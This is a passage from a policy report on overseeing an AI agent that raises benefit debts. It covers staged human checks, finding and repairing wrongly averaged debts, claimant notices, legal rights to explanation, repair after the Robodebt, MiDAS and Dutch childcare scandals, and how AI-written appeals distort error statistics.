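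Not all doctors have accepted the approach. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). An agency would do better to consult its appeals staff and claimants' advisers before it sets the stages.

For the income-review agent, the stages could be:

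| Stage | Cases of each type | What officials check | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 300 | Every letter and debt before it takes effect | No severe errors, and no more than 6 wrong |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every debt before recovery starts, and letters afterwards | No severe errors, and no more than 20 wrong |
| 3 | All later cases | The random and risk-ranked reviews | Return to stage 1 after a pause or a major change |

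A case's type might be part-year work, several employers or self-employment. Rare types may stay at stage 1 for years, which is reasonable because the agency has little evidence about them. Where the law requires an official to approve every debt, officials still do so at stage 3.

Agencies can also loosen checks for a bad reason, a lack of people to do them. The UK's tax authority, HMRC, stopped child benefit for families after travel data wrongly showed that they had emigrated. It had dropped a check against payroll records, which could have shown that a parent was still working in the country. Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not 'adequately consider' impact* (2026) reports that about 23,000 families wrongly lost the benefit and that the National Audit Office linked the decision to drop the check to a lack of experienced staff. If the income-review agency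 loses half its reviewers, it should have the agent open fewer cases until it can replace them.

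## Correcting decisions and repairing harm

Suppose a reviewer confirms that the income-review agent spread Elena Ruiz's $13,000 in wages over a whole year, although she worked for only half the year. Cancelling her debt takes a few minutes, but it takes much longer to find everyone else whose wages the agent treated this way and reverse the consequences of their debts.

### Responding to one confirmed error

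1. Stop recovery. The agency suspends deductions on every debt that might have the same fault, before it knows which debts are wrong. It also stops the agent from raising new debts based on annual totals. If a debt turns out to be right, the agency has lost only a few weeks' payments.

2. Search the logs. The search starts with the pattern in Ruiz's log, a single annual total followed by 26 equal amounts. It then looks for variations, since the agent may have spread other people's wages over 20 fortnights or rounded them unevenly. It goes back to the first version of the agent that could have made the mistake and includes debts that people have already repaid. Suppose it finds 14,000 of the 100,000 cases, of which 2,500 ended in a debt. Experts then check 300 of the other 86,000 cases. Even if none of the 300 has the fault, the search could still have missed about 1% of those cases, or 860.

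3. Recalculate. The agency gets the missing dates from employers, and a fixed-rule calculator works out the debts again. If nobody can supply the dates, the agency cancels the debt, because it cannot prove it. Suppose 700 debts fall to zero, 200 shrink, 1,500 stay the same and 100 should have been larger. It is best to leave those 100 out of the exercise and have an official consider them separately. The law may require the agency to recover the money, but people will be reluctant to respond to a correction that could increase their debt.

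4. Notify people. The agency writes to all 2,500, including those whose debts did not change, so that they can dispute the new calculation.

5. Refund the money. If Ruiz has made ten repayments of $65, the agency returns $650 and cancels the remaining $1,300. She should not have to apply. The agency also has to label the payment, or the agent may later treat it as undeclared income. Australia needed legislation to deal with a similar problem. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* describes a plan to exempt Robodebt compensation from tax and income tests, and parliament passed the bill in September, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

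6. Trace later effects. A false debt may have influenced other decisions, some of them outside the agency.

| Later effect | Where to look | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Late fee or penalty | Payment system | Refund it with the debt |
| Fraud marker or sanction | Fraud team's files | Remove it and reverse what followed |
| Refused loan or new claim | Decisions made after the debt | Decide again and pay any arrears |
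| Debt collector's record | Data sent to contractors | Recall it and get written confirmation |
| Higher risk ranking | Training data | Correct the label and retrain the model |
| Rent arrears or borrowing | Only the person knows | Ask, and accept small claims without receipts |

### Why waiting for complaints fails

The appeal rate in Robodebt's pilot was about 2%. At that rate, only 18 of the 900 people whose debts were too high would appeal, and the agency would keep collecting from the other 882.

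Many people do not come forward even when a government writes to them and offers money. The second Robodebt settlement covered only people who registered, and the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned that anyone who missed the deadline could not claim. About 125,000 people registered, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The government had asserted unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, so fewer than 30% of them can have registered. Some may have decided that the payment wasn't worth the effort. But Beach quoted an objection that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they had to register, because the first settlement had not required it.

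Dutch figures also suggest that a government finds more victims by checking systematically than by waiting for objections. According to government answers reproduced on berthub.eu, a full assessment recognised 14,805 parents as victims after a quick first check had missed them, while 92 gained recognition only after they objected. The comparison is rough because the full assessment had already found most of the missed parents before the objections came. Some of the later recognitions may also have been mistaken.

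### A notice that a person can use

A notice should tell Ruiz which records the agency used, which step changed the result and how she can dispute it. She should get it in Spanish, as she asked. In English it could read:

> Dear Elena Ruiz, you do not owe us any money. We have cancelled your debt of $1,950 and will return the $650 we took from your benefit, with interest, within 14 days. You do not need to apply. An AI system reviewed your earnings from July to June using the tax office's total, your employer's annual total of $13,000 and your own declarations. It wrongly divided the $13,000 evenly over the year, which made it look as if you earned $500 a fortnight while you were on the benefit. An official approved the debt without checking when your job ended. Your employer's record shows that it ended on 31 December. If we had used that date, we would have found no debt. If you disagree,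 or if the debt led to late fees, missed rent, a benefit that we refused or any other loss, you can call the number below or reply to this letter in any language. Someone who did not work on your case will look at it. You can ask for copies of all the records, and you can appeal to the tribunal free of charge. Accepting the refund does not affect these rights.

The original debt notice should have contained the same kind of information, so that Ruiz could correct the mistake before recovery began.

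### Legal rights to an explanation

In its Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment of February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice set out what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to know how the system had used their personal data to reach the result. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be, because neither is concise and easy to understand. If a company says an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

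The sentence in Ruiz's notice about the date her job ended is this kind of explanation, and auditors can use replay to check whether it is true. The right applies only to solely automated decisions, but these can include debts that officials sign, if the officials nearly always adopt what the agent proposes (see the section on scope).

New rules in the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the earlier restrictions on automated decisions in February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". If such a decision is significant, the organisation must give people information about it and let them put their case, contest the result and have a person step in. The Act permits more automated decisions than the old law did, but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health records. An official who approves 60 debts an hour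 without opening a file is probably not meaningfully involved, though courts will have to decide how much involvement is enough.

American claimants rely mainly on the constitutional right to due process. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must give people a hearing and adequate notice of its reasons before it ends their welfare payments. K.W. v. Armstrong applied due process to a formula that Idaho used to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Many budgets fell without an explanation that people could challenge. In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld an order against the cuts. The next year, the trial judge ruled that the formula itself was too unreliable to satisfy due process, partly because the state had built it on a small and flawed set of records.

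Record matching raises the same issue. In Barry v. Lyon (2016), another appeals court held that Michigan did not give people adequate notice when it stopped their food benefits because their details matched a list of arrest warrants. The notices did not give people enough information to identify the match or work out how to correct it.

### Repair after three failures

Repair took years in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, and in two of them it is still going on.

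| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About A$751 million recovered and due for refund; A$587 million in two settlements | About US$21 million in refunds; a US$20 million settlement | More than €1.7 billion by the end of 2025 |
| Time | Scheme ended in 2019; last payments expected in 2028 | Lawsuit began in 2015; settlement in 2022 | Target for final offers is the end of 2027 |
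| People | About 125,000 registered for the second settlement | About 40,000 accused; the settlement covered those who had lost money | More than 69,000 applications assessed |
| Common complaint | Compensation too small, some people excluded | Years in court before any compensation | Long queues and changing rules |

Australia's first settlement, in 2021, paid about $112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was, so lawyers went back to court and negotiated a further $475 million. Under the second settlement, most people the government took money from can choose to receive $1,750 without evidence. People who paid nothing, or who really owed at least as much as they paid, can get $1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Anyone eligible can instead ask for an individual assessment,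 which may pay up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness alone.

Services Australia expects the fixed payments to go out between October 2026 and March 2027, according to *New robodebt class action settlement* (updated October 2026). Individual payments should start in mid-2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended. Running the settlement may cost up to $60 million, or about $480 for each person who registered. The court awarded $35 million of the compensation to the company that helped finance the case. The company has appealed, Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

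People who supplied their own earnings in reply to a Robodebt letter get nothing if the government based their debt on those earnings. The judge considered this fair because the debt did not come from averaging. Five people objected, one of whom said they had suffered anguish despite doing nothing wrong. To apply this distinction, an agency needs a record of which method produced each debt.

SBS News estimates that Robodebt cost the government more than $2.4 billion. This figure seems to include every cancelled debt, even money the government never collected, since $1.763 billion in unlawful debts plus the two settlements comes to $2.42 billion. Refunds and settlements alone come to about $1.41 billion. Ministers had expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years.

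In Michigan, the state returned about $21 million after its reviews, but people who had lost homes or gone bankrupt also wanted compensation. The state argued that it could not be sued for damages. In Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could seek money for violations of their right to due process. The state agreed to the $20 million settlement a few months later. An equal split among all 40,000 people accused would have given each person only $500, although not everyone qualified.

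The Dutch government tried to act faster by offering at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim, but parents had to apply. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the state secretary for finance, reports that officials had fully assessed all 69,000-plus applications by the end of 2025. According to government answers published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026), about 60% of recognised parents received the minimum, and the average was about €40,400.

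A large flat payment helps people whose losses are hard to prove, but it also makes it expensive to recognise someone as a victim by mistake. At least 20,000 parents were wrongly recognised as victims, according to people close to the assessments who spoke to the newspaper NRC. NRC's estimate rests on seven sources, not a new count of the files. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) relays NRC's findings that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings about the mistakes, and that the mistakes delayed help for real victims. At €30,000 each, the mistaken payments would cost €600 million, and the government will not ask for the money back.

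Parents who lost more than the flat payment have waited longest. In February 2026, about 9,000 were in the queue for a committee that could handle about 900 cases a year, according to the Tweede Kamer letter. The government has since simplified the system to two routes. Parents can tell their story to a foundation, SGH, which estimates their losses, or list the losses themselves on a government website. Parents who use the website can get an offer within a month, but four out of five choose the foundation. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that SGH completes about 300 claims a month and would need to complete at least 675 to meet the 2027 target. Moinat's parliamentary questions, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), cite a report that parents wait 180 days before SGH takes up their claim. In a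 letter on 1848.nl, the government acknowledges that repeated changes to the scheme led some victims to hold back.

The state may have to pay still more. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the state secretary about the ruling.

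An agency with good logs could avoid some of these delays by refunding the debt at once, adding a modest fixed sum for everyone whose record contains the fault, and keeping individual assessment for people with larger losses. The Dutch could not do this easily because they had to identify victims from applications. Fixed payments will still be too high for some people and too low for others, but these mistakes cost much less at $1,750 than at €30,000.

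### Appeals as evidence of errors

Appeals can reveal faults that a random sample misses, because claimants know things that are not in the file. But the number of appeals is a poor measure of how often the agent is wrong, since it also depends on whether claimants have the time, confidence and help to appeal.

Suppose the agent raises false debts against 600 English speakers and 600 Spanish speakers, and 8% of the first group and 2% of the second appeal and win. The agency will see 48 successful appeals from English speakers and 12 from Spanish speakers, and might conclude that the agent treats English speakers worse. A random sample of cases would show that the two groups had the same number of false debts.

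For each appeal, auditors should record what the person appealing says went wrong, at which step, and whether that person had help. They should also count cases in which the agency backed down before a hearing. If the agency settles every strong appeal early, the tribunal sees only the weaker ones, and the agency's record there will make its decisions look better than they are.

### AI tools and the rise in claims

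Citizens now use AI to write appeals, which makes the appeals easier to produce but harder to interpret. To find out how widely this affects governments, Schmitz and colleagues searched 12 countries and listed 2,288 services where demand might have surged. They kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made applying easier, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or another credible source had attributed the change to AI. Language models did much of the searching, and people checked every case. The 84 remaining cases included 19 in justice and legal services and nine in benefits and social protection.

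In 87% of the cases, the likely cause was that language models could cheaply write legally sophisticated text, while people still did the rest of the process themselves. Submissions became longer or more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%. Some German social courts, which hear benefit disputes, largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. There was no evidence that claimants had become more likely to win.

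The study cannot show that AI caused these surges. Some began before ChatGPT came out, and an official with a backlog may find AI a convenient explanation. But officials can easily overlook AI use in short online forms, so the researchers think they probably missed some cases.

British courts are seeing similar increases. Judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, drew 2,630 applications in England and Wales in the first half of 2026. A senior judge suspects that people without lawyers are using AI to file claims. Guy and Tomlinson (2026), in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, suggest a way to test this. If AI is producing many weak claims, judges should be refusing a larger share at the first stage, where claimants need permission to proceed. At the same pace, the year's total would be 5,260, or 44% more than in 2025. (Guy and Tomlinson give 36%,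 apparently because they divided by the average of the two years.)

Employment tribunals, which hear claims against employers, have less capacity to handle an increase. New claims rose by 39% in a year and the backlog reached 64,000, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. Boughey (2026) writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have also drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies in Australia.

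A rise in appeals can mislead an auditor in either direction. Suppose the income-review agent raises 10,000 debts a year and 1,200 of them are false, before and after AI tools become common:

| | Before AI tools | After AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals against false debts | 60 (5% of 1,200) | 180 (15% of 1,200) |
| Appeals against correct debts | 88 (1% of 8,800) | 440 (5% of 8,800) |
| All appeals | 148 | 620 |
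| Share that succeed | 41% | 29% |

The agent's error rate has not changed, but an auditor who counts appeals would think the agent had become four times worse, and one who looks at the success rate of appeals would think it had improved. Three times as many people have had a false debt cancelled, which is a gain, but the tribunal has four times as many appeals to hear.

AI tools could also make appeals more representative if they help people who could never afford a lawyer. They will do less for people who don't use them or never received the letter about their debt. Auditors can check how representative appeals are by comparing the people who appeal with a random sample of everyone assigned a debt.

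An agency can reduce the tribunal's workload by correcting known faults before anyone has to appeal, which is fairer than deterring appeals with fees. If 15% of the 900 people whose debts were too high would otherwise have appealed, the look-back search prevents about 135 appeals.
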